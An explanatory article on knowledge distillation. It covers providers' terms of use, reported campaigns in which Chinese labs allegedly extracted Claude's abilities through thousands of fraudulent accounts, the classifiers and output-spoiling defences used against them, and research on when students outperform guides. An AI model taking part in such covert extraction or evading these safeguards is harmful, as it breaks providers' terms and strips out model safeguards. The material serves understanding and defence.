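A guide can also change partway through a training run if the developer refers to it by a short name. The Japanese blog post *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* quotes a warning in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that short names such as "opus" come to refer to newer models over time. To stay with one version, a developer has to give the full name, such as "claude-opus-4-8".

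Publishing the guide's answers solves much of the problem for methods that use a stored set, since other researchers can train new students on the same text. Saved replies from a live guide are less useful because they refer to what one student wrote in one run, and a second student will soon write something else.

### What the terms of use permit

Distillation is an ordinary, lawful technique, and the disputes over it are about permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate training method and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek did this when it trained small students on R1, its own model.

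The guide's owner can also give permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to train models on its output. Using an open guide like this requires computing time instead of a fee per answer. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a service that let customers fine-tune its smaller models on answers from its larger ones, although the student stays on OpenAI's servers.

The general terms for closed models are more restrictive. In 2025 OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own, and Google's terms for the Gemini API barred them from developing models that compete with that service. Anthropic's commercial terms had a similar rule against training competing models. Its usage policy also barred customers from training a model on Claude's inputs and outputs without permission, even one that would not compete.

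A company that trains a private model to sort its own complaints is probably not competing with a general chatbot, so it may be free to do this under a rule against competing models, but not under one that requires permission. Model providers revise their terms often, so a developer needs to check the version in force when sending the queries, along with any separate agreement with a cloud provider. Researchers also need to consider whether they are competing, because a student model they publish might compete with the guide even if they never sell it.

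A developer cannot assume that a closed model's owner will treat using the model as a judge differently from copying its answers. The activities Anthropic objected to in its February 2026 account included having Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that it served as a reward model for another company's reinforcement learning. This technically resembles ROPD.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation" and notes that it often breaks a developer's terms of use or licence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation attacks" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without its developer's authorisation. Small projects do not fit Anthropic's description, but they can still break a developer's terms of use or licence.

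### The dispute with Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly targeted abilities including programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic cited its terms of use and its regional restrictions, since it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

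DeepSeek's alleged share was under 1% of the total, and smaller than the 200,000 answers in Microsoft's GAD experiment. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student gained, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can improve a student more than millions of routine ones, and a single exchange in a long programming task may contain far more text than a chat reply.

Later accusations involved more companies and higher volumes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, named seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu. CyberScoop reports that operators linked to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, they would have matched the February total in less than six days. According to ThePrint, Anthropic alleged that the aim was to improve Alibaba's Qwen models.

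The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI supported the accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In their view, distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

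The advisory states that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before every Claude model on the list, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until August and September of that year. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, at least for the original R1. DeepSeek could have used some of the listed models to train later versions.

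The volume is also weak evidence that distillation was central to the companies' work. DeepSeek used 4.3 billion tokens from its own model just to train its small R1 students, and the initial training of a large language model uses trillions. Still, a few billion tokens are plenty for fine-tuning, which gave the small R1 students most of their mathematical ability.

DeepSeek had given its own account of R1's origins in 2025, before these accusations. Its researchers wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that the base model had learned from web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They denied deliberately including synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of that initial training. Both accounts could be partly true, since a model can learn from a guide's text on the web without its developers querying the guide.

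Anthropic based its attribution of the February campaigns on network addresses, request details and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in the outcome. It argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. It also warns that distilled models may lack the original model's safeguards.

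The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter such extraction by foreign "entities of concern". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on April 22, 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Committee approval does not make a bill law. Contracts with the model's owner remain the main constraint on an ordinary developer.

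### Defences and their effect on other developers

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October 2026 claim that, on early evidence, new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, or about 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller. Losing 90% of this data also would not necessarily make a student 90% worse, since distillers may still obtain answers and summaries.

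According to Xu, Anthropic defends against distillation by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, using classifiers to stop attempts to extract it, and imposing tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. It also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens.

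The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, so a developer who legitimately sends 200,000 requests could lose up to 200 of them, and the live guide in the earlier example could lose about 1,000. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that such safeguards block, provided the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%. The money lost would be small. A bigger worry is that the blocked requests may not be a random sample. If prompts that ask for detailed working are the most likely to trigger the classifier, the training set will have too few of those examples.

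According to Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking*, Claude can use its earlier reasoning only if the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged. This rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Developers may need to rewrite agent software that shortens long conversations or changes the available tools midway. Otherwise, requests fail unless the developer chooses to drop the affected reasoning, which may greatly increase the number of output tokens.

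The rule matters for guided training because trainers often restart an episode from an earlier point or let two models take turns. Under the rules in Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking*, another company's model can take a turn at the end of a conversation, and Claude's earlier reasoning remains usable. A student model can therefore act after Claude and hand control back. But if the trainer replaces one of Claude's earlier actions with the student's, Claude can no longer use any of its reasoning from after the change. Anthropic also ties the reasoning from some models to the account that produced it, so laboratories with separate accounts cannot continue each other's saved episodes from those models with the reasoning intact.

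OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a similar approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, with particular emphasis on protecting exact reasoning traces.

Some defences change the guide's answers without telling the user, which is more troubling for legitimate developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) had already described a way to do this. The guide's owner uses another model as a stand-in for the student and estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm the stand-in. The guide then chooses harmful tokens slightly more often. Its answers remain useful to a reader, but its reasoning traces become poor training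 material.

*Antidistillation Sampling* presents spoiling a model's outputs as training data partly as an alternative to hiding reasoning and token probabilities, since hiding them also inconveniences honest users. But if the owner wrongly suspects a developer, that developer would pay full price for spoiled data and might never learn why the student did badly. The final answers could all be correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. A better test is to train a small student on a few thousand of the new answers before buying the rest, and compare it on held-out problems with a student trained on the same number of answers from another guide.

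## Whether the student can do better than its guide

A student can outperform its guide on the score it was trained to raise, on another measure of the same task, or in general ability. The GPT-2 student that outscored GPT-3 did better in the first sense, because the classifier that supplied its training reward was also used to score the test. The student that slightly outscored GPT-5-Chat did so in GPT-4o's ratings of chat answers, which differ little between models of very different ability. Neither result is good evidence of greater general ability.

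Whether the student outperforms its guide can also depend on how many attempts each gets. A student that always solves the same 70% of problems outperforms a guide with a 60% chance of solving each one when both get a single attempt, but not when both get several.

A student that copies its guide perfectly only matches it. To do better, the student needs either a reward that doesn't come from the guide or some way to keep the guide's good answers and discard its mistakes.

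### A reward from outside the guide

An automatic check of the result rewards any correct answer, even one the guide could not have written, so a student that learns from the check can surpass the guide and keep improving until it is always right.

Some trainers combine such a reward with a penalty for moving away from the guide. The student then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ πᵍ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible student has

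π(y | x) ∝ πᵍ(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / λ).

If the guide solves a problem 60% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this student would solve it 80% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 0.2. But it would never write an answer that the guide gives zero probability, however high the reward, and this is a reason to reduce the penalty gradually.

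The clearest examples of students outperforming their guides come from small agents. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, students that learned from both a language model's advice and the environment's reward beat their guides on four of five tasks. The students had practised those tasks for thousands of rounds and the guides had not, so the result applies only to skill at a particular task.

### Choosing among the guide's answers

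Training on only a guide's correct answers should, in theory, lift the student above the guide. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant experiment in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, although they designed it to study reinforcement learning. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. They sampled many answers to each training problem, kept up to eight correct ones, and fine-tuned a student on them. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

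| Guide | Student | Guide's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained version | The same version | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained version | Original model | 74.8% | 74.2% |

None of the students clearly beat its guide. The first student improved from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems, where the researchers had used the answer key to choose the answers, but it had mostly learned those particular problems. These guides were no larger than their students, so a stronger guide's correct answers might teach more.

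### Averaging out random mistakes

A student can also improve on its sources without a reward or an answer key, if those sources make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts whose output it copied.

Suppose three guides answer three questions, and each gets a different one wrong.

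| Question | Guide A | Guide B | Guide C | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each guide scores 67%, and so does a student that learns the mixture of their answers exactly and answers with the same randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a student cannot beat the best guide when all the guides answer the same range of questions, because its score is the average of theirs. But a student that always gives its most probable answer scores 100%, because it in effect takes a majority vote. A developer can get close to this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token.

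Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of online games between players rated no higher than a set limit, without telling the models the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a weak player might blunder but most players would not.

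A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Its training games were less varied, and the researchers suggest that better players' mistakes are less random. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 players is not just random mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to repeated answers from one closed guide. Suppose the guide gives the correct answer to the pen problem, "8 euros", in 60 attempts out of 100. A student that gives the guide's most common answer is then always right on this problem. If the guide instead answers "8 euros" 40 times and "24 euros" 50 times, that student is always wrong, while the guide is still right 40 times out of 100. For long solutions, the trainer should find the most common final answer rather than the most common full solution, because different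 workings can lead to the same result.

A fair comparison would test the student against the guide's majority vote, which a developer can get by sampling the guide several times and taking its most common answer. A student that has learned to give this answer in one attempt saves money but is no more accurate than the vote.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with GPT-2 and simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each expert knew only a fraction of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero.

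A vote can fail when experts share misconceptions, as real experts often do. Abreu and colleagues found that a student could still surpass the experts it learned from if they wrote mostly about what they knew, so that correct statements on each subject outnumbered the shared mistakes. A developer could imitate this by using several closed models, each for the subjects it handles best. Multiple samples from one guide are a poor substitute because they share its misconceptions.

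Zhang and colleagues relate their result to weak-to-strong generalization, a term from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues on large language models that learn from smaller or less trained ones. In that setting, the student is the more capable model and may already know things its supervisor doesn't. A small student with a stronger guide has less knowledge it could use to correct the guide's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a model's success in cancelling out its experts' mistakes is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond their ability.

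### Mistakes that the student inherits

If a guide makes the same mistake every time, a student can move closer to the guide without getting better at the task. Suppose a company has a special rule for 10% of its complaints. The guide has never seen the rule, so it sorts those complaints wrongly, but it sorts all the others correctly. A student trained on the company's own records follows the rule, sorts 95% of all complaints correctly, and agrees with the guide on 85%. If the student then trains on the guide's answers until it agrees with the guide on every complaint, its accuracy falls to 90%.

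Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this with three small neural networks. One represents the true task f, one the guide g and one the student s. The true task depends on a factor that the guide cannot represent. The student's error on the task exceeds its distance from the guide by

½E[(f − s)²] − ½E[(g − s)²] = ½E[(f − g)²] + E[(f − g)(g − s)].

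When the student copies the guide perfectly, the last term is zero and only the guide's own error remains. Hara and Hino prove that making the missing factor more important increases the student's error on the task but does not change its training, so the developer would see the same falling training loss however important the factor was. In their calculations, the excess error was also nearly the same for students of every size, so a larger student would not have helped.

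They contrast this with earlier studies in which the guide's errors were random and a well-tuned student could surpass it. The networks they studied are far simpler than language models, but the identity above holds for any three functions. A developer can check for the problem by having people label a few hundred examples, then tracking the student's accuracy on these as well as its agreement with the guide.

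### A student with only its guide's feedback

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes students whose main training had neither an outside reward nor an answer key. The guide was Qwen3-8B, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. Each student wrote its own solutions to about 13,600 mathematics problems, and the guide computed the probability it would have given each token. The token's advantage was

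A = −clip(log π(a | s) − log πᵍ(a | s), −1, 1).

If the student gives "2" and "3" a probability of 0.5 each in the pen problem, and the guide gives "2" a probability of 0.92 and "3" almost zero, then "2" gets an advantage of +0.61 and "3" gets −1. The method needs the guide's probability for every token the student wrote, so this guide was not a black box.

The researchers trained the students in two modes. In thinking mode, the student reasons at length, writes a marker that ends the reasoning, and then answers. In non-thinking mode, it answers directly. Before the main training in thinking mode, the students learned the format either from another source's short solutions or from the guide's own correct solutions.

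The table gives averages over three mathematics tests. For pass@n, the students had 32 or 48 attempts at each problem, depending on the test. The thinking-mode students here began with the short solutions.

| Student | Pass@1 before | Pass@n before | Pass@1 after | Share of guide's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, non-thinking | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 92% |
| 1.7 billion, non-thinking | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 74% |
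| 0.6 billion, non-thinking | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 55% |
| 4 billion, thinking | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 76% |
| 1.7 billion, thinking | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 46% |
| 0.6 billion, thinking | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 34% |

The guide scored 59.5% without thinking and 85.7% with it. One would expect the students to score lower than the guide, as they did, because a student that received the best possible feedback would only reproduce the guide's probabilities. The two smaller students also scored lower in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, although the thinking guide was much stronger. This resembles the capacity gap, in which a stronger guide produces a worse student.

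In all 27 combinations of student size, training route and test, the trained student's pass@1 stayed below its own pass@n from before training. This limit is less severe than it sounds, because exceeding it would require a student to solve more problems in a typical single attempt than it had previously solved across dozens of attempts. Some students did become able to solve new problems. On AIME 2026, the 4-billion-parameter student in thinking mode solved 12 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 21 afterwards. But most of the gain in pass@1 came from problems that the students could already solve sometimes.

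In thinking mode, the students also became much less likely to end their reasoning. Within the first ten training steps, the share of solutions in which the smallest student ended its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%, and the larger students' shares also fell sharply.

The cause is that the guide's feedback favoured stopping mostly where a student had already stopped. At the points where a student had ended its reasoning in its first solutions, the guide typically gave the end marker a high probability, between 0.67 and 0.98 depending on the student. In a typical solution that ran on to the length limit, that probability never rose above about one in ten million, so the feedback did not push the solution to end. Training kept the stops that followed a correct answer and removed most of the others. Before training, 52% of the largest student's stops came after a correct answer, compared with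 4% of the smallest student's, so training left the smallest student with almost none.

The right number already appeared in 21% to 30% of the unfinished solutions that could be checked, four to seven times as often as chance would predict, and the students usually wrote tens of thousands more characters after it. In a separate test, the researchers inserted the end marker into unfinished solutions that a standard version of the smallest model had written. The model then answered correctly 36% of the time on problems it had usually solved before training.

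A closed guide cannot give this kind of feedback, so its students would not lose the ability to end their answers in quite the same way. A trainer could also discourage running on directly by giving unfinished answers a reward of zero. Copying a guide's text does not always prevent the problem. The two smaller students that began with 1,524 of the guide's own solutions never finished an answer in the final tests. They marked more than 150 answers per attempt on average, often replacing a correct one with a wrong one. The main scoring rule counts an attempt as correct if any marked answer is right, so it overstates how useful these students would be in practice.

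### Whether training extends what a student can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. Their evidence comes from models that learned from a verifiable reward without a guide. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models solved more than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read some of the solutions and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard school problems that an original model had solved.

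A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its original model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current reinforcement learning, can add new ways of reasoning, but their evidence for this contrast comes from only one distilled model.

This is compatible with *Solving Without Stopping*, where distillation rarely extended what students could solve, because the students were trained differently. The R1 student copied complete solutions, many of which it would probably never have written itself, while the Qwen3 students only received feedback on their own text in the main stage of training. A closed guide can supply complete solutions, so it can still provide the kind of help that worked in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

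The content of the guide's solutions also seems to matter. Kim and colleagues trained a student on a guide's answers, using only questions the student could already solve at least occasionally. Its accuracy rose, but it could not solve noticeably more problems than before. DeepSeek's own distilled student became more accurate and could also solve more problems. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge in DeepSeek's data, but DeepSeek also used far more data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

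Other replies dispute the claim that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. A problem solved in one attempt out of eight is already almost certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it cannot raise pass@256 and can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

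Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with no or almost no successes. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of 30, and stayed within half a point of the original model's score on three other tests. Their method prevents most of the loss, but the evidence for a net gain is weak. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that the losses occur mainly on problems the original model rarely solved, and reduces these losses by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems.

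A model that becomes more reliable at each step can solve long problems that it could not solve before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem even once in 256 attempts. At 90% per step, it solves the problem in 12% of attempts. Practice on short problems could therefore enable a model to solve long ones.

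Reinforcement learning may work better with a small amount of guidance than with reward alone. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems at the limit of what each student could solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the student on a guide's solutions to 20 to 43 of these, continued with reinforcement learning, and ran the whole cycle three times. Averaged over five students and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

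That is a large effect for so few solutions, but some of it may come from learning to present answers properly. One student, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 before training. DeepSeek had reported 92.8% for its older 7-billion-parameter student on the same test. Such a low score suggests that the length limit or answer format kept the result below the model's actual ability. The method also chose its training problems differently from plain reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the lead. Cai and colleagues do not compare their students with the guide.

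A student may be able to overtake its guide on single attempts without learning to solve any new problems. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the non-thinking guide had a pass@1 of 59.5%, while the 4-billion-parameter student solved 73.6% of the problems at least once before training. A reward that made the student reliable on most of those problems would take it past the guide. The thinking guide, however, scored 85.7% in one attempt, while the same student's pass@n in that mode was only 76.8%. To overtake that guide, the student would have to learn to solve problems it had failed in every attempt.

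## Which guides help which students

The strongest available guide does not always produce the best students. In the 2023 film-review experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-2 guide produced slightly better students than GPT-3 did. More recent studies have compared many guides under one training method, which shows more clearly what makes a guide suitable.

### The capacity gap

The capacity gap is the finding that, beyond some point, a stronger guide produces a worse student of a given size. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Distillation Scaling Laws* for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict general text. Their students and guides had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters.

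They measured each model by its loss, the average of −log p over the true next tokens of unseen text. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the right token. They fitted this formula to 697 results:

L_s = L_g + L_g^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_g / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_s is the student's loss and L_g is the guide's. The student has N parameters and trains on D tokens. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach on D tokens of ordinary text without a guide. The other letters are fitted constants.

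The terms after L_g, the guide's loss, measure how far the student falls short of its guide. This shortfall shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more text, and grows as the guide improves. A better guide therefore helps the student only as long as the guide's loss falls faster than the shortfall grows. The guide's size and training data affect the student only through the guide's loss.

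The table applies the fitted constants to two students that each train on 512 billion tokens.

| Guide's loss | Student with 198 million parameters | Student with 1.82 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 2.42 | 2.21 |
| 2.0 | 2.45 | 2.08 |
| No guide | 2.44 | 2.08 |

The small student does best with the middle guide, and does no better with the strongest guide than with none. The larger student keeps improving as its guide improves. The formula has an error of about 1%, or 0.02, so the differences in the small student's column are close to the smallest it can reliably distinguish. However, in their measured results, Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse with stronger guides.

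They explain the gap with a simple mathematical model. For example, suppose a task has four parts, each with a true weight of 1, and the squares of a guide's weights can add up to at most 1. A weak guide that can represent only the first part gives it a weight of 1, while a strong guide that can represent all four gives each a weight of 0.5. The strong guide is more accurate, with an error of 1.00 compared with 1.73, where the error is the square root of the summed squared differences from the true weights. But a student that can represent only the first part does better with the weak guide. Its error is 1.73 when it copies the weak guide's weight of 1 and 1.80 when it copies the strong guide's 0.5, because the strong guide puts some of its limited weight on parts the student cannot learn.

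Small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle showed the same pattern, although language models do not have exactly this limit. Giving the guide more training data could harm the student as much as making the guide larger could.

Some students had a lower loss than their guides, but only when the student was larger than the guide and trained on a limited amount of the guide's output. With enough training, the student's loss rose back towards the guide's.

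These results apply only partly to closed guides. The students learned from the guide's full next-token probabilities, and Busbridge and colleagues expect similar behaviour with sampled text but did not test it. Students that learned only from the guide's most probable token became overconfident, and more training made this worse. A developer who always collects the guide's most likely answer may run into the same problem. Sampling with normal randomness should reduce it. Most of the models scored close to chance on a test of school mathematics, so the formula may not hold for reasoning.

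### Matching reasoning traces to the student

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, studied the kind of text a developer might collect. Eleven guides, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote reasoning traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned five students on each guide's traces, which gave 55 guide-student pairs, and repeated the whole process three times.

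The table shows average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests for six of the guides and four of the students.

| Guide | Guide's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
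| Nemotron-Super (49 billion) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

QwQ-32B produced a better student than the 235-billion-parameter guide in all five cases and than DeepSeek-R1 in four, although both of those guides themselves scored higher than QwQ-32B. Even the 4-billion-parameter guide matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 with most students.

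OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were poor guides for every student. Yang and colleagues suggest that students learn less easily from the reasoning of a distant model family, but the Llama student learned more from the small Qwen guide than from Nemotron-Super, which belongs to the Llama family. Each student also trained on only 5,000 traces, and more data might help students adapt better to an unfamiliar style.

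To predict which guide will suit a student, the researchers propose the rank-surprisal ratio (RSR):

RSR = Σₖ min(rank of token k, 100) / Σₖ −log π(token k).

The sums run over the tokens of the guide's trace, and both the ranks and the probabilities π come from the student before training. The student's most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on. A low ratio is better. Suppose a trace contains these three tokens:

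| Token | Student's probability | Rank | −log π | Rank divided by −log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Surprising but plausible | 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Very strange | 0.0001 | 80 | 9.21 | 8.7 |

The student learns most from tokens that it would seldom write but still ranks near the top. It learns little from tokens it already expects, and very strange tokens are far from anything it would write. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this idea. It scored 47.6% after training on Magistral-Small's traces, which were the least surprising to it, and 42.7% after training on the much more surprising traces from GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-8B's traces, which were between the two in surprise, raised it to 52.0%.

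For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 guides by RSR and by how well the student did after training. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.86 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Ranking the guides by their own test scores gave 0.23. A sample of 200 traces per guide worked as well as all 5,000. When the researchers used RSR on such samples to choose among six guides, they picked the best one for three of the five students.

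RSR can also be used to choose individual traces. Each problem had 33 traces, and training Qwen3-14B on the one with the lowest ratio gave 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for random choices and 77.4% for the best single guide. Four of the five students did better with traces chosen this way than with any single guide.

The accuracy of these predictions depends on the cap on rank. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70, so a developer may need to adjust the cap for other tasks. Nearly all the tests were in mathematics. RSR works with a closed guide because it needs only the guide's text and the student's probabilities, but the study used full reasoning traces, which may not be available from a closed guide.

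### A narrow task with labelled data

*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 guides on a much narrower task. The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had to diagnose faults from simulated sensor readings of a motor-driven hinge that unfolds parts of a spacecraft. Each guide received readings and the correct diagnosis, and wrote an explanation. Automatic checks removed explanations that quoted numbers missing from the readings, changed the diagnosis or revealed that the guide had been told the answer. The student then trained on the remaining explanations and on 2,400 labelled records without explanations.

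Across the nine guides with complete tests, a student's score had a correlation of −0.07 with its guide's own diagnostic score and 0.92 with the number of the guide's explanations that passed the checks. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest diagnostic score, 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1, but supplied only 122 explanations, and its student scored 0.589. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.383 but supplied 687 explanations, and its student scored 0.773.

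This is weak evidence that a guide's accuracy does not matter. With only nine guides, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.6. The guides also had the correct diagnosis, so even one that was bad at finding faults could write a useful explanation. The number of explanations depended partly on how much the researchers budgeted for each guide, so they could not separate the guide's effect from the effect of the amount of data.

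Eight of the nine students scored higher than their guides, but Sun and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair because only the students had trained on the labelled records. Without the labels, one student's score fell from 0.767 to 0.375. A student that trained on all 8,000 labelled records and no explanations scored 0.868, compared with 0.780 for the best guided student. A developer who already has thousands of labelled examples should therefore try training on them alone before paying for a guide's explanations.

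Two students gave a complete answer in the required format only 62% and 44% of the time, compared with at least 94% for the others. Both had learned from guides whose explanations averaged 1,215 and 1,327 characters, while no other guide averaged more than 725. The students may have copied the length without learning to finish properly, much as some mathematics students failed to learn when to stop reasoning. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards and have only two cases, so they treat it as a hypothesis.

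### Guides in the wrong environment and students that are too small

A guide may also be poor at the student's exact task, or the student may be unable to learn what the guide does. *DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem. In its method, the guide takes over during training when its next-token probabilities differ too much from the student's. The method needs the guide's probabilities, so it would not work unchanged with a closed guide, but both problems could affect other methods too.

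The researchers estimate how much a student could gain from takeovers by calculating

h = 1 − (student's score without takeovers) / (guide's score).

If the guide scores 80% and the student 60%, h is 25%. Takeovers usually improved the student's average score when h was above about 10% and usually did not when it was lower. This pattern held in 19 of 23 comparisons, but many of them shared the same models and tasks, so they are not 23 independent tests.

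The guide for the online shop WebShop had trained on a different product catalogue and page format, and it completed only 18.7% of tasks in the researchers' rebuilt version. At the last shared evaluation, a student trained without takeovers completed 21.2% of tasks, while one trained with them completed 11.6%. A guide's published score can therefore be misleading even when the test has the same name, so a developer should first run the guide in the student's exact environment.

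In the second example, a guide with 7 billion parameters completed 86.9% of ALFWorld's household tasks. A student with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 0.8% without takeovers and 1.0% with them, while a 3-billion-parameter student with the same guide reached about 80% either way. The small student trained for at most 140 updates and the larger one for 400, so more training might have narrowed the difference. Still, the small student's h of 96% is weak evidence of what it could learn. One remedy, which Busbridge and colleagues describe from earlier research, is to train a medium-sized model first and use it as the small student's guide.

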